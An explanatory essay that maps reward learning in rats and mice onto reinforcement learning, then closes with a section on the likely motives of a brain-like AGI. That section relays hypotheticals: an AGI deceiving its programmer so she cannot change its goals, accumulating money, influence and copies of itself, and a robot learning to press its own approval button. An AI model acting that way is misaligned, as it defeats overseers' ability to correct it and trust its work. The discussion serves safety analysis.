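In Pavlovian learning, a cue comes to trigger a response regardless of what the response achieves. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, note that theorists had usually treated such learning as model-free. They argue that explaining the salt experiment requires a model, because the rats must have known what the lever predicted, not only how bad it had been.

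In their equations, value depends on the external situation, s, and on the state of the body, m:

V(s, m) = r(s, m) + γ × average of V(next s, m)

The average is over the situations that might come next. When m changes, a model-based learner can recalculate V using r for the new m, while a model-free learner has only the old V.

*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) had already proposed adjusting the stored value directly, using a factor, κ (kappa), for the current state of the brain and body. In one version, κ multiplies the learned reward, but a positive κ can't make −10 positive. Another version adds log κ, which would have to be 18 to turn −10 into +8. If the same κ applied to every cue, the sugar lever's value would rise from 8 to 26, but the rats treated that lever just as before. As Dayan and Berridge point out, κ works only if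 the brain knows which reward each cue predicts, and that knowledge is already part of a model.

The model need not involve imagining a long series of events. Ivan Pavlov thought a cue comes to activate some of the same sensory brain areas as the thing it predicts. If the lever activates part of the rat's response to salt, the rat might treat the lever somewhat as it would treat salt. According to Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, the psychologist Frederick Toates added in the 1980s that the body's current condition changes how strongly a cue attracts an animal, much as it changes how pleasant the food is.

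This still doesn't explain the new r(s, m). Dayan and Berridge suspect that evolution has built some revaluation into areas below the cortex. They cite a 1982 study in which rats without a neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex, still revalued what they had learned when they developed a salt appetite. The orbitofrontal cortex was more active in Robinson and Berridge's experiment, but the 1982 result suggests that rats can revalue without it. Dayan and Berridge say that nobody had yet proposed a complete algorithm for this kind of valuation.

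### What dopamine contributes

In 21 other rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that neurons produce after being active. When sodium-depleted rats saw the salt lever, Fos in the VTA was more than 450% above its level in normal rats. Salt appetite without the lever produced no significant increase there. But no group with normal sodium levels saw the lever, so the lever alone might have caused part of the rise.

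An earlier study that Dayan and Berridge describe did make this comparison, in the ventral pallidum, which receives signals from the nucleus accumbens. Neurons there fired more when rats with a salt appetite heard a sound that predicted salt than they did with either the sound or the appetite alone. The rats could not approach the sound, so the extra firing did not simply reflect movement towards it.

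Dayan and Berridge suggest that the dopamine system may carry values computed with a model as well as stored ones. But Fos doesn't measure dopamine release, and the VTA also contains other kinds of neuron. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) provides more direct evidence that the response of VTA dopamine neurons to salt depends on the animal's sodium balance. It also found that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens did not reduce salt appetite. Dopamine may therefore reflect the new value of salt without creating the appetite for it. The study does not show whether a rat needs dopamine to approach a lever that only predicts salt.

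### Reward as a reduction in need

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, offer a formula that could supply the missing +8. They describe the body by a list of quantities, such as temperature and blood sugar, each with an ideal level called a setpoint. An animal's drive, D, is the distance between its present state, H, and the setpoints. If an outcome changes the body by an amount K, its reward is the resulting fall in drive:

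r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose that sodium is the only quantity, its setpoint is 100, drive is the plain distance from 100, and a squirt of salty water adds 10:

| Sodium before | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| 96 | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| 80 | 20 | 10 | +10 |

The same formula makes the squirt a punishment or a reward, depending on the rat's need. Keramati and Gutkin also prove that an animal that maximises its discounted reward minimises its total discounted drive, but only if γ is below 1. For example, one course of action might take the drive from 5 to 9 and then to 2, while another takes it from 5 to 3 and then to 2. Without discounting, both earn a total reward of 3, because the later gain in the first course cancels the loss from the dangerous rise to 9. With γ = 0.9, the first earns −4 + 0.9 × 7 = 2.3 and the second 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9, so the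 animal prefers the safer course.

The formula defines the reward for an outcome that has already arrived, but the rats approached the lever before any salt came. In the version that Keramati and Gutkin illustrate, a model-free learner learns from this reward. Even if it kept separate values for "lever, normal sodium" and "lever, depleted", it would have no experience of the second. That value could start at zero, but then the learner would have no reason to approach the lever.

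The theory can explain the result if the animal puts a predicted outcome into the formula. Keramati and Gutkin assume that the brain estimates K from the taste of food, since the body takes much longer to absorb the food. If the lever makes the rat expect the taste, the rat could use the same estimate to compute a reward of +10 before tasting anything. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning in the basal ganglia* (2020) similarly lets the body's state adjust learned values at the moment of choice, and uses salt as an example. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) applies the theory to dopamine.

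### Byrnes's model, step by step

Steven Byrnes proposes a way that a learned prediction could feed into an innate rule about salt. In *Two subsystems*, part of a series he revised in January 2026, he divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala, hippocampus and cerebellum. He thinks its output is useless at first and improves through learning. The Steering Subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and its circuits are largely innate.

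This division creates a problem. Evolution can build in a rule such as "when sodium is low, salt is good", because the brainstem receives taste signals of its own. It can't build in a rule about the lever, because no rat is born with neurons for that lever, and the genes can't specify which cortical neurons will come to represent it. Something has to translate the rat's learned knowledge into terms that an innate circuit can use. In Byrnes's model, this happens as follows:

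1. The cortex, or Thought Generator, settles on a thought, for instance "the lever is out and I'm going over to it". A thought can combine what the animal perceives, what it plans to do and what it expects to follow. The animal's senses and its world model limit which thoughts are possible.
2. Learned predictors called Thought Assessors, in the striatum and nearby areas such as the amygdala, each use the thought to predict one innate signal. There may be hundreds or thousands of them. One guesses the thought's valence, meaning how good or bad it is overall. Others predict more specific things, such as an imminent taste of salt.
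3. The Steering Subsystem combines these predictions with its own information about pain, hunger, sodium and so on.
4. It then sets the actual valence. It can accept the guess from the valence predictor, or override it with a value from its own circuits.
5. If the valence is positive, the thought grows stronger and can control the muscles. If it is very negative, the cortex drops the thought and produces another.
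6. Signals from the Steering Subsystem then train the Thought Assessors to predict better, and train the cortex to produce thoughts with higher valence. The cortex also learns by predicting its sensory input.

With the numbers used earlier, the model treats the thought of approaching the salt lever like this:

| | Normal sodium | Depleted |
|---|---|---|
| Guessed valence | −10 | −10 |
| Predicted taste | Strong salt | Strong salt |
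| Steering Subsystem | Accepts the guess | Overrides the guess |
| Actual valence | −10 | +8 |
| Thought of approaching | Dropped | Kept |

The Learning Subsystem doesn't have to change between the two columns. Afterwards, though, the valence predictor has an error of 8 − (−10) = 18 to learn from. With α = 0.5, its next prediction would rise from −10 to −1. Because it also receives signals about the state of the body, it could learn to make this higher prediction only when sodium is low.

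In reinforcement learning terms, the Thought Generator is roughly the actor and the world model together, and the valence predictor is the critic. This differs from the standard account, in which the dorsal striatum is the actor. The Steering Subsystem acts as the reward function, but valence mixes reward and value, which the usual formula for δ keeps as separate terms, r and V. Valence comes from the critic when the Steering Subsystem accepts the critic's guess, but from an innate circuit, as a reward would, when it overrides that guess.

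Byrnes presents this model as what he currently believes, not as a consensus among neuroscientists. He doesn't claim to have invented the division into two subsystems, and names the neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins among those who describe a similar one. His explanation of the salt experiment is his own, and he has changed it before. He now warns that an earlier post, *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, contains many mistakes.

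### Thirsty rats that had to taste first

Rats don't always adjust to a new need so readily. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (Byrnes, 2024) compares the salt result with work by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry, and tested them with the lever and chain disconnected, so that neither delivered anything. The rats did not favour the lever, even though sugar water would have relieved their thirst. But rats that had drunk sugar water while thirsty before the training pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain.

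Byrnes suggests that timing could explain the difference. In the salt experiment, the lever was out for eight seconds and the liquid came as soon as it withdrew. A rat that pressed for sugar water still had to walk to a drinking place and open a flap. He proposes that predictions of specific bodily signals fade quickly with a delay or distraction, while the valence prediction extends much further ahead. When the rat thought of pressing the lever, the Steering Subsystem would then receive no strong prediction of drinking, and the rat would have to rely on what it had learned about valence.

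An accidental finding supports this. Rats that had learned to press for food while hungry kept pressing when they were full, but seldom opened the flap to the food. Rats that had learned while full and were then tested hungry showed the opposite pattern. In both groups, pressing depended on past experience, while opening the flap, the last action before eating, depended on current need.

In a related experiment from 1983, rats could get salty water behind one door and plain water behind another. For some rats, pressing a lever opened the salt door, and the plain-water door opened by itself. For the rest, the lever opened the plain-water door. Once the rats were short of sodium, both groups pressed the lever, now disconnected, equally often, although only one group had ever obtained salt with it. How much they pressed depended on their need for sodium and on how much salty water they had encountered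 in the cage. Byrnes interprets this to mean that the cage itself made the rats expect salt, which raised the valence of whatever they thought of doing, including pressing the lever.

Dayan and Berridge discuss another explanation for the thirsty rats' behavior, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues proposed in 2005. A rat's planning system might predict that sugar water should be good for thirst, but the prediction would be uncertain because the situation is new. The rat would then rely on a habit until a taste removed the uncertainty. A Pavlovian prediction might be less uncertain, since the animal doesn't have to judge whether its action will work.

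Even Pavlovian responses don't always change as soon as a reward loses its value. *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* (2015) reports that rats were still attracted to a cue for sugar after the sugar had lost its value. Dayan and Berridge suggest that bodily needs may act more directly on a cue than a newly learned aversion does. Byrnes also allows that salt may simply differ from sugar water.

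Repeating the salt experiment with a gap of several seconds between the lever and the salt would test timing more directly. If Byrnes is right, depleted rats should be much less attracted to the lever, whereas a planner that still remembered the link between lever and salt should approach it anyway. The experimenters would first have to check that the rats had learned the link despite the gap, for example by confirming that they avoided the lever while their sodium was normal.

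### An objective that depends on need and thought

In a textbook problem, reward depends on the state of the environment and the agent's action. The office worker gets a reward of 10 for eating noodles and none for sitting at her desk. In Byrnes's model, the signal that trains her also depends on what she is thinking. If she is hungry at her desk and thinks "I'm about to go for noodles", the thought can immediately have a high valence. If she thinks about her tax return instead, the valence may be negative, even though she is still at her desk and has done nothing different.

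Bodily need and learning can therefore both change what counts as good. Bodily need changed the salt lever from repulsive to attractive overnight. Learning changed which situations could trigger the innate rule about salt, while the rule stayed the same. Before the rats learned what the lever predicted, it could not have triggered the rule, however short of salt they were. Afterwards, the rule could reward the thought of approaching the lever.

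Whether this means that the animal's objective changes depends on how one describes it. In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, the objective is always to stay near the setpoints, and only the means vary. One could also make Byrnes's model fit the textbook account by counting thoughts among the agent's states and actions, which would make the reward a fixed function of a much larger state. But that state would include the agent's own learned predictions, whereas a textbook reward function is normally part of the environment and doesn't depend on what the agent expects. The values the critic has to learn also keep changing, so a value that was accurate yesterday can be wrong today even though nothing outside the animal has changed.

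### Could an ordinary agent do the same?

Adding the sodium level to an agent's state would be the simplest way to try to reproduce the result, but it is not enough on its own because the agent still has to guess the value of a combination it has never met. It could generalise from milder cases, which Byrnes raises as an alternative to his own explanation. The rats' ordinary food probably contained a little salt, and they may sometimes have been slightly short of sodium, so they could have learned that salt was good when they lacked it.

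Whether this works depends on how the agent generalises. Suppose that it measures saltiness from 0 to 10 and need from 0 to 1, and that two formulas fit everything it has experienced:

| Saltiness, need | Saltiness × (2 × need − 1) | 2 × need − saltiness |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 0 (training) | −10 | −10 |
| 1, 0 (ordinary food) | −1 | −1 |
| 1, 0.6 (food when slightly depleted) | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| 10, 0.9 (test) | +8 | −8.2 |

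An agent that had learned the first formula would approach the lever, and one that had learned the second would avoid it. Learned reward predictors like those in MuZero and Dreamer have the same problem, since past rewards don't show which formula is right. Researchers could test whether the rats learned the rule from milder shortages by raising rats on a diet that never let their sodium fall, then repeating the experiment. If these rats still approached the lever at first sight, they could not have learned the rule that way.

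An agent that knew Keramati and Gutkin's reward formula would not have to generalise, because it could apply the formula to the salt it expected. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024) describes artificial agents whose reward depends on internal bodily states in this way. Ordinary model-based reinforcement learning can therefore account for the salt experiment, provided the planner can calculate the reward for states it has predicted but never experienced.

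Byrnes doubts that the cortex could do this calculation itself. An animal's real reward depends on hormones, pain receptors and innate circuits with huge numbers of neurons, and the cortex has no copy of this system. In his model it doesn't need one, because the Thought Assessors send a prediction of the taste to the innate circuit, which responds according to the body's current need.

This arrangement should be less flexible than a known formula. An agent that knew the formula could work out, while it had plenty of sodium, how good salt would be tomorrow, when it expected to be depleted. The innate circuit can use only the current sodium level, so to prepare for tomorrow's need, the rat would have to rely on a valence prediction learned from earlier shortages.

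## Backpropagation, episodes and learning in a living brain

A prediction error shows that a network was wrong, but not which of its many connections to change. Working that out is called credit assignment. MuZero and Dreamer do it with backpropagation, which calculates a separate correction for every connection, but nobody knows how the brain does it.

### A separate error for every neuron

In a simple network, input neurons connect to "hidden" neurons, which connect to an output. A deep network has several hidden layers. Backpropagation trains it as follows:

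1. In the forward pass, the network makes a prediction and stores the activity of every neuron.
2. Comparing the prediction with the target gives the error at the output.
3. In the backward pass, each hidden neuron gets an error of its own, which is the sum of (outgoing connection × error of the neuron it reaches).
4. Each connection changes in proportion to the receiving neuron's error × the sending neuron's activity.

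(For neurons with a curved response, step 3 also includes the slope of the curve.)

Suppose a critic predicts 4 for a lunch worth 5, so the error is +1. Hidden neuron A affects the prediction through a connection with weight +1, and hidden neuron B through one with weight −2. Backpropagation gives A an error of +1 and B an error of −2, so A should become more active and B less. If each changes by 0.1 in this way, the prediction rises by 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. If both neurons instead receive the same error of +1 and become more active by 0.1, the prediction changes by 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, which makes it worse.

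Dopamine is closer to an error signal shared across neurons than to the separate error that backpropagation computes for each neuron. The striatum's three-factor rule (input activity × output activity × dopamine) works when a neuron's effect on behaviour is fixed, as it roughly is for a D1 neuron, but not for a hidden neuron whose effect depends on later connections.

A deep network can still learn from one broadcast error if its neurons vary their activity at random and keep the variations that precede good outcomes. Doya's rule for the actor does this. But if 1,000 neurons vary independently and have equal effects on the outcome, each one's effect is about 3% of the total fluctuation (1/√1,000). It takes on the order of 1,000 trials to separate that effect from the rest, and larger networks need more.

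### Why neurons seem unable to do it

The backward pass needs the strengths of the outgoing connections, but signals cross most synapses in only one direction. The brain would need a second set of connections that run backwards and always match the forward ones in strength, and no known mechanism keeps two such sets equal.

Backpropagation's two passes are another difficulty. *'Backpropagation and the brain' realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* lists biological problems with backpropagation, including its separate phases for acting and learning and the need to store the earlier activity in the meantime. An animal's neurons keep responding to the world while it learns. Each neuron would also need an error signal that can be positive or negative, even though neurons can't fire at a negative rate, and that signal must not be confused with ordinary input.

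A network can learn even if its backward connections don't start out matching its forward ones. In a method called feedback alignment, errors travel back through fixed random connections. As the network learns, its forward connections come to resemble the random ones closely enough for the errors to be useful.

### Mice that learned half of a task

The clearest link so far between dopamine and deep networks comes from Liebana, Laffere and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and a mouse earned a drop of water by turning a wheel to bring the pattern to the centre. On some trials no pattern appeared, and the researchers rewarded either choice at random. The task stayed the same from the first day. Of 40 mice, 30 reached 70% correct, after a median of 19 days and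 3,376 trials.

The mice first developed a preference for one side, whatever the screen showed. Some later learned to respond correctly to both patterns. Others used only one pattern, for example turning right when it was on the right and left whenever it wasn't. These mice were as accurate as the rest, because the absence of one pattern is also informative. A mouse's early preference predicted which pattern it would be using weeks later.

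Liebana and colleagues measured dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum throughout. At first it rose only with the water. Later it rose with the pattern too, but in one-sided mice this happened mainly for the pattern they used. Suppose that such a mouse uses the right pattern and is correct on 80% of trials on either side. With a reward of 1, two possible errors are:

| Rewarded trial | Error using all cues | Error using the pattern only | Dopamine at the outcome |
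|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern on the right | 0.2 | 0.2 | Small |
| Pattern on the left | 0.2 | 1 | Large |

A standard RPE would use everything that helps the mouse predict reward, including the absence of the right pattern. The dopamine signal instead matched a partial error that ignored this absence.

Further experiments tested what mice learn from the signal. Five mice whose dopamine release was suppressed during training stayed at about 50% correct, though they still became faster and developed side preferences. In trained one-sided mice, stimulating dopamine after wrong choices reduced accuracy only when the pattern they used was on the screen, whereas giving water after wrong choices affected all trial types. Dopamine in this region therefore seems to train links between the patterns and choices, while a real reward trains more than those links.

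### What the network explains

Liebana and colleagues reproduced these results with a network that has one hidden layer and two pathways. One pathway carries the patterns. The other carries whatever is the same on every trial, such as the sound that starts it, and produces side preferences. For a single pattern, the prediction is w₂ × w₁, where w₁ connects the input to the hidden layer ("cortex") and w₂ connects the hidden layer to the output ("striatum"). When that pattern appears,

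change in w₂ = α × w₁ × (reward − prediction from patterns)

change in w₁ = α × w₂ × (reward − prediction from everything)

Each connection's change is multiplied by the strength of the other connection, so learning is slow while both are weak. In the fitted model they start at about 0.05 and 0.2. Ignoring the other pathway, a reward of 1 raises the prediction by about (0.05² + 0.2²)α, or 0.04α. Once both connections have reached 0.7, the same reward raises it by about 0.5α, more than ten times as much. This accounts for the long period when the mice seemed to learn nothing. A version of the model in which only w₂ could change had no such plateau and never became one-sided.

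The slow periods occur near saddle points, connection settings where the average change is zero even though better settings exist. A network near the one-sided saddle point already predicts most rewards, so it has little error left to learn the other pattern from. Networks that never learned the task stayed near earlier saddle points, which may explain why ten of the mice failed.

The paper doesn't show that the brain uses backpropagation, though its title could suggest it does. The step that seems biologically implausible is that the rule for w₁ contains w₂, a connection further downstream. The model assumes this step, and nobody measured a matching signal in the cortex of these mice. The recorded dopamine corresponds to the error for w₂, which any three-factor rule could use.

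A deep network with a single total error also fitted the behaviour. Only the stimulation results favoured separate errors, and the researchers reproduced them by raising the model's learning rate on incorrect trials, 1,000-fold for dopamine and fivefold for water. The model also depends on its wiring, since a fully connected version did not reproduce the data. The study is good evidence that mice learn in more than one layer, but it does not establish how the earlier layer gets its error.

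### Dopamine as a vector

If dopamine neurons carry different errors, they might give each region more than one error signal, but their axons spread widely and the dopamine mixes. Wärnberg and Kumar (2023), in *Feasibility of dopamine as a vector-valued feedback signal in the basal ganglia*, simulated a striatum that had to produce a four-dimensional pattern, with one dopamine neuron signalling the error in each dimension. Each dopamine neuron released dopamine at ten random places, so every striatal neuron received its own mixture of the four errors.

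The mixtures served as the random connections of feedback alignment, and after 5,000 attempts the output closely matched the target. When every striatal neuron received the same dopamine signal, the network did no better than one that learned only in its output connections. The spread of dopamine had to be intermediate, because with too little spread most neurons received nothing, and with too much they all received the same sum. Learning was also worse when dopamine lingered longer than the features of the movement lasted. Wärnberg and Kumar assumed that the midbrain already has the four errors, so their model addresses only how to deliver them.

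There is some evidence for such errors. *Striatum-wide dopamine encodes trajectory errors separated from value*, a paper in *Nature*, reports that dopamine in mice reflected how their speed and direction differed from the best path to a goal (abstract reproduced by Neuroscience News).

### Error signals in the branches of cortical neurons

The large pyramidal neurons of the cortex could keep errors separate from ordinary input. According to *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites*, sensory input arrives mostly on branches near the cell body, while feedback from higher areas arrives on distant branches called apical dendrites. A neuron could then receive both at once instead of in separate passes. In the model from *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning*, the error is the excitation from higher areas minus the inhibition from neighbouring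 cells, so it can be negative even though firing rates cannot.

To look for such errors in a living brain, researchers have to know what each neuron should do. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) assigned the neurons' roles themselves. They chose eight or ten neurons in each mouse's retrosplenial cortex, an area near the back of the brain, and split them at random into two groups. Activity in one group rotated a striped pattern towards a target angle that brought sugar water, and activity in the other rotated it away. Over two weeks, six mice learned to keep the first group active and quieten the second.

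The researchers compared activity in each neuron's dendrites with activity near its cell body. As the pattern approached the target, the dendritic signals were relatively strong in the helpful neurons and relatively weak in the unhelpful ones. This reversed when the pattern moved away. All six mice showed the difference, which a single error signal broadcast to every neuron could not produce. When the researchers activated inhibitory cells that act on the apical dendrites, the signals disappeared and the mice learned less well.

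*Nature* published the work in February 2026. In MIT's account, Mark Harnett, who led the team, calls it the first biological evidence for neuron-specific teaching signals in the cortex. It is not yet evidence for backpropagation, which uses the error itself, whereas the dendritic signals followed the rate at which the error was changing. Francioni and colleagues don't know where the signals come from, or whether they change synapses or only guide activity from moment to moment. Activating the inhibitory cells made the neurons less active overall, which could have harmed learning in other ways.

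### Settling before learning

In *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) question whether the brain should be approximating backpropagation. In their alternative, called prospective configuration, the network first receives the correct outcome, and its hidden neurons settle into activity that fits it better. The connections change only after this settling, to make that activity more likely next time.

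In their example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. Suppose that one hidden neuron links the sight to both predictions, all three connections have a weight of 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. With backpropagation, the missing sound gives the hidden neuron an error of −1. The weights from the sight to the hidden neuron and from the hidden neuron to the sound both fall to 0.9.

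With prospective configuration, the hidden neuron settles where the squared mismatches add up to the least, at an activity of 2/3. That is too low for the smell, so the smell now has a positive error, and its connection grows a little to compensate. At the next river, the bear predicts:

| | Before | After backpropagation | After settling first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound of water | 1 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
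| Smell of salmon | 1 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Settling first corrects the sound more slowly here, but a higher learning rate could change that, so it is more useful to compare how much each method damages the correct prediction per unit of correction. That ratio is about 0.53 with backpropagation and 0.16 with settling.

In simulations by Song and colleagues, this reduced interference sped up learning in a 15-layer image-recognition network, and the advantage over backpropagation grew with depth. It also helped when the network learned from one example at a time. However, activity has to settle before each change to the connections. Song and colleagues note that an unexpected reward quickly alters activity in several cortical areas, as their theory predicts, but many other theories predict this too.

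### Episodes and one unbroken life

Learning from one example at a time matters because agents and animals get their experience so differently:

| | Typical artificial agent | Animal |
|---|---|---|
| After a failure | The environment resets | It carries on from where it is, if it survives |
| Order of training | Shuffled batches | As events happen, plus replay |
| Number of lives | Often many copies in parallel | One |
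| After training | Weights often frozen | Learning continues |

This contrast is harder to see in the laboratory, where the trials are much like an agent's episodes. The mice in these experiments faced hundreds of similar trials a day, with a pause between them. Outside the laboratory, an animal has to decide for itself when one problem has ended and another has begun.

A system with frozen weights can also adapt. Wang and colleagues' model of the prefrontal cortex learned new tasks through changes in activity alone, and a language model can likewise use a fact from earlier in a conversation. But such a system loses what it has learned when its activity or text is cleared, unless something else stores it.

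### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

Engineers shuffle and replay experience largely because training a network on many similar examples in a row can damage what it has already learned. When learning a new task overwrites an old one, this is called catastrophic forgetting.

Long training causes a different problem by making the network less able to learn anything new. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues trained networks on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of image apart. They scored the networks only on each new task, not on how well they remembered old ones. Accuracy fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th task, about the same as for a network with no hidden layer.

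One cause is that artificial neurons can go silent. A common type outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If training changes its connections so much that the total is negative for every image, its output and the slope of its response are always zero. Backpropagation then gives it an error of zero, so it can't recover. As more neurons go silent, fewer are left to learn the next task.

Dohare and colleagues kept their networks able to learn by continually resetting a small share of the least useful neurons to random starting values. Clare Lyle and colleagues, also in 2024, traced the loss of this ability to several independent causes and found that no single remedy was enough in every case. Limiting the size of the connection weights and keeping the inputs to each layer in a steady range worked well together.

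Brains lose plasticity too. Kittens raised seeing only vertical stripes don't fully recover normal vision later, and adults find some kinds of learning harder than children do. But a healthy adult can still learn thousands of new things in sequence, so the brain must have some protection that the standard networks lack. It is not known whether this protection resembles random resetting.

### How much experience learning takes

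Song and colleagues repeat the common claim that backpropagation needs many more exposures than the brain does. This was true of the original MuZero, which trained on 20 billion frames of each Atari game, equal to more than ten years of continuous play. But EfficientZero matched typical human scores after about two hours of play.

Liebana and colleagues' mice trained for about 30 minutes a day, and the median learner took nine or ten hours of training to reach 70% correct on a choice between left and right. That is longer than EfficientZero needs to learn an Atari game. The comparison is unfair to the mice, because they had to discover the task without shaping or instructions and could stop trying when they were no longer thirsty. Still, it shows that animals are sample-efficient on problems that suit them, but not on every task.

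People still do far better than EfficientZero's successor at new games, though the reasoning models in Botos and colleagues' comparison came close to human performance. Those models could draw on text, and people could draw on a lifetime of experience with objects and goals. The gap may therefore come more from what a learner already knows than from how efficiently its learning rule uses each new example.

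### Which differences are essential

Dividing experience into episodes is mostly a convention, since the equations of TD learning apply equally well to an endless stream of experience. Resets make experiments easier to repeat and keep the agent from getting stuck. Developers also choose to freeze the weights after training, because a fixed system needs less computation to run and they can test it once and expect the same behaviour later.

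Shuffled batches are harder to give up because they compensate for a weakness of backpropagation. Work on plasticity and prospective configuration suggests that other methods could reduce this weakness, but most of the evidence comes from networks much smaller than those in today's leading agents.

More fundamentally, each synapse in a brain can change only in response to signals that physically reach it, while a computer can look up any connection in a network. A brain also can't copy its connections into another brain. A thousand copies of an artificial agent can practise separately and combine their corrections into one set of weights, but each mouse has to learn the wheel task for itself.

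## What the mapping predicts about the motives of a brain-like AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that could do almost any intellectual work that people can do. Nobody knows in detail how to build one from the brain's main learning algorithms, so predictions about the motives of such a brain-like AGI depend on assumptions about its design. Many of these predictions come from Byrnes, who assumes it would have a world model, an actor, a critic that never stops learning, and a reward function that programmers write.

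### Four predictions and their premises

| Prediction | Premises |
|---|---|
| The agent pursues what its critic has learned to value, which may not be reward | The critic's current estimates decide between plans, and the critic learns mainly from direct experience |
| Subgoals gain value of their own | The critic passes value back to earlier states without recording why they are good |
| The agent gathers resources and protects its present aims | It plans well, understands its own situation and cares about the distant future |
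| Its motives keep shifting | The critic goes on learning after the agent leaves its training environment |

The first prediction is that a brain-like AGI may know that an action would bring a reward, yet not be motivated to take it until it has received that reward. Similarly, someone who reads about cocaine may be sure that it would feel intensely good and still have no desire to take it. Reading has changed her world model but not her critic, which rates her plans. If she took the drug, the reward would change the critic as well. This prediction depends on the AGI's design, however, since MuZero's predictions of reward can affect its choices directly.

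The office worker's street door shows how subgoals gain value. It acquired a value of 8.1 although she never got food there, and that number doesn't show whether the door is good in itself or only a route to noodles. An agent could likewise come to value money or information that had usually preceded reward. But a planner can notice that a subgoal has stopped being useful, as the worker did when she heard about the flooded kitchen. Byrnes once argued that brain-like systems mix final and instrumental goals, but in January 2026 he deleted that passage, calling its contents wrong, confused or redundant. The claim that the two kinds of goal mix is safest when applied to the critic's stored values, not to the whole agent.

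The third prediction is that very different goals lead to the same intermediate ones, which is known as instrumental convergence. In *The technical alignment problem*, part of his series on brain-like AGI, Byrnes imagines an AGI that wants to cure cancer and sees its programmer open her laptop to change its goals. Letting her do so would make a cure less likely, so its critic rates that plan badly. Tricking her into leaving it alone would make a cure more likely, so the AGI keeps that plan and works out the details. It needs no built-in drive for self-preservation to do this. The same reasoning would lead the AGI to acquire money and influence, and to make copies of itself.

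This requires aims that reach weeks or months ahead. A critic that discounted as steeply as the mouse circuit in Campbell and colleagues' experiment would give almost no weight to rewards a month away. But people make plans for next year, so a brain-like AGI presumably could too. People also care about things other than distant outcomes, such as keeping a promise, and Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI might have a similar mixture of motives.

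The mapping predicts that a brain-like AGI's motives will shift as its critic keeps learning. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes compares the training environment to a childhood home. Parents can shape a child's behaviour while they supervise it, but after years in a distant city the grown child may find that other habits suit her better. On this view, an AGI's lasting motives depend mostly on its reward function and the real world.

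The last two predictions are in tension, since an agent that protects its aims would try to stop its critic from changing them. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) gives a human example: Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to start wanting them. An AGI could likewise avoid experiences that would change its aims. It might also alter its own learning rates, which is much easier in software than in a brain. Byrnes considers such resistance a very strong default but not inevitable, because an agent may also have desires that make it welcome some changes. People fear brainwashing, for example, but many are glad that their desires have changed with age.

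An agent's motives could drift while it doesn't understand its own learning, and then settle once it can control that learning. Its long-term motives may therefore depend heavily on when it gains that control and what aims it happens to have at that point.

Programmers might try to keep control of the AGI by adjusting the weights of its innate drives. This could change its plans at once, much as sodium loss changed the rats' response to the salt lever. Byrnes likes this possibility, but he accepts that an AGI with long-term aims would try to take over the controls.

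### A button that always comes with the task

Suppose programmers train a robot by pressing an approval button whenever it finishes a task. The reward function gives 10 for each press. The critic adds up two learned numbers, one for "task done" and one for "button pressed", which both start at zero. With a learning rate of α = 0.25, the first press produces an error of 10 and raises each number by 2.5. The second produces an error of 5 and raises each to 3.75. Both settle at 5 because the two events always occur together, so there is no evidence in training about which one brings the reward.

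The robot then considers pressing the button itself without doing the task:

| | Task done | Button pressed | Plan: task, then button | Plan: button alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of training | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| After one press alone | 5 | 6.25 | 11.25 | 6.25 |
| After many presses alone | 5 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| After much more experience of both plans | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the effort of doing the task subtracts 2 from its value, the task is worth 8 at the end of training and pressing the button is worth 5, so the robot does the task. By the last row, the task is still worth 8 but the button is worth 10, so the robot just presses the button. If the effort subtracts 6, the task starts at 4 and the button at 5, so the robot prefers the button before it has ever pressed it.

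In the last row the critic predicts reward perfectly, which is bad for the programmers. Their reward function always rewarded presses, and the robot worked only because its critic hadn't learned this. This kind of failure is what AI researchers call specification gaming, where a system satisfies the literal specification of its goal in a way its designers did not intend. Programmers could stop the critic from learning at the end of training, but Byrnes thinks a complete stop would be too crude. He also warns that an agent with frozen desires might apply them badly to situations and ideas it met later.

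The AGI's motives also depend on the order of training. Suppose the programmers had first rewarded finished tasks directly and added the button later. "Task done" would already be worth 10, so the button's value would stay at 0, as in the blocking experiments. A single accidental press would then produce an error of 10, and the button's value would start to rise.

The critic can also credit only things the agent represents. If the robot never thinks about the wire behind the button, the wire gains no value, even though cutting into the wall and connecting the wire directly would bring the same reward. Byrnes therefore expects such an agent to want the button pressed without necessarily wanting to bypass it. He warns that an AGI trained this way might still torture people unless they pressed the button.

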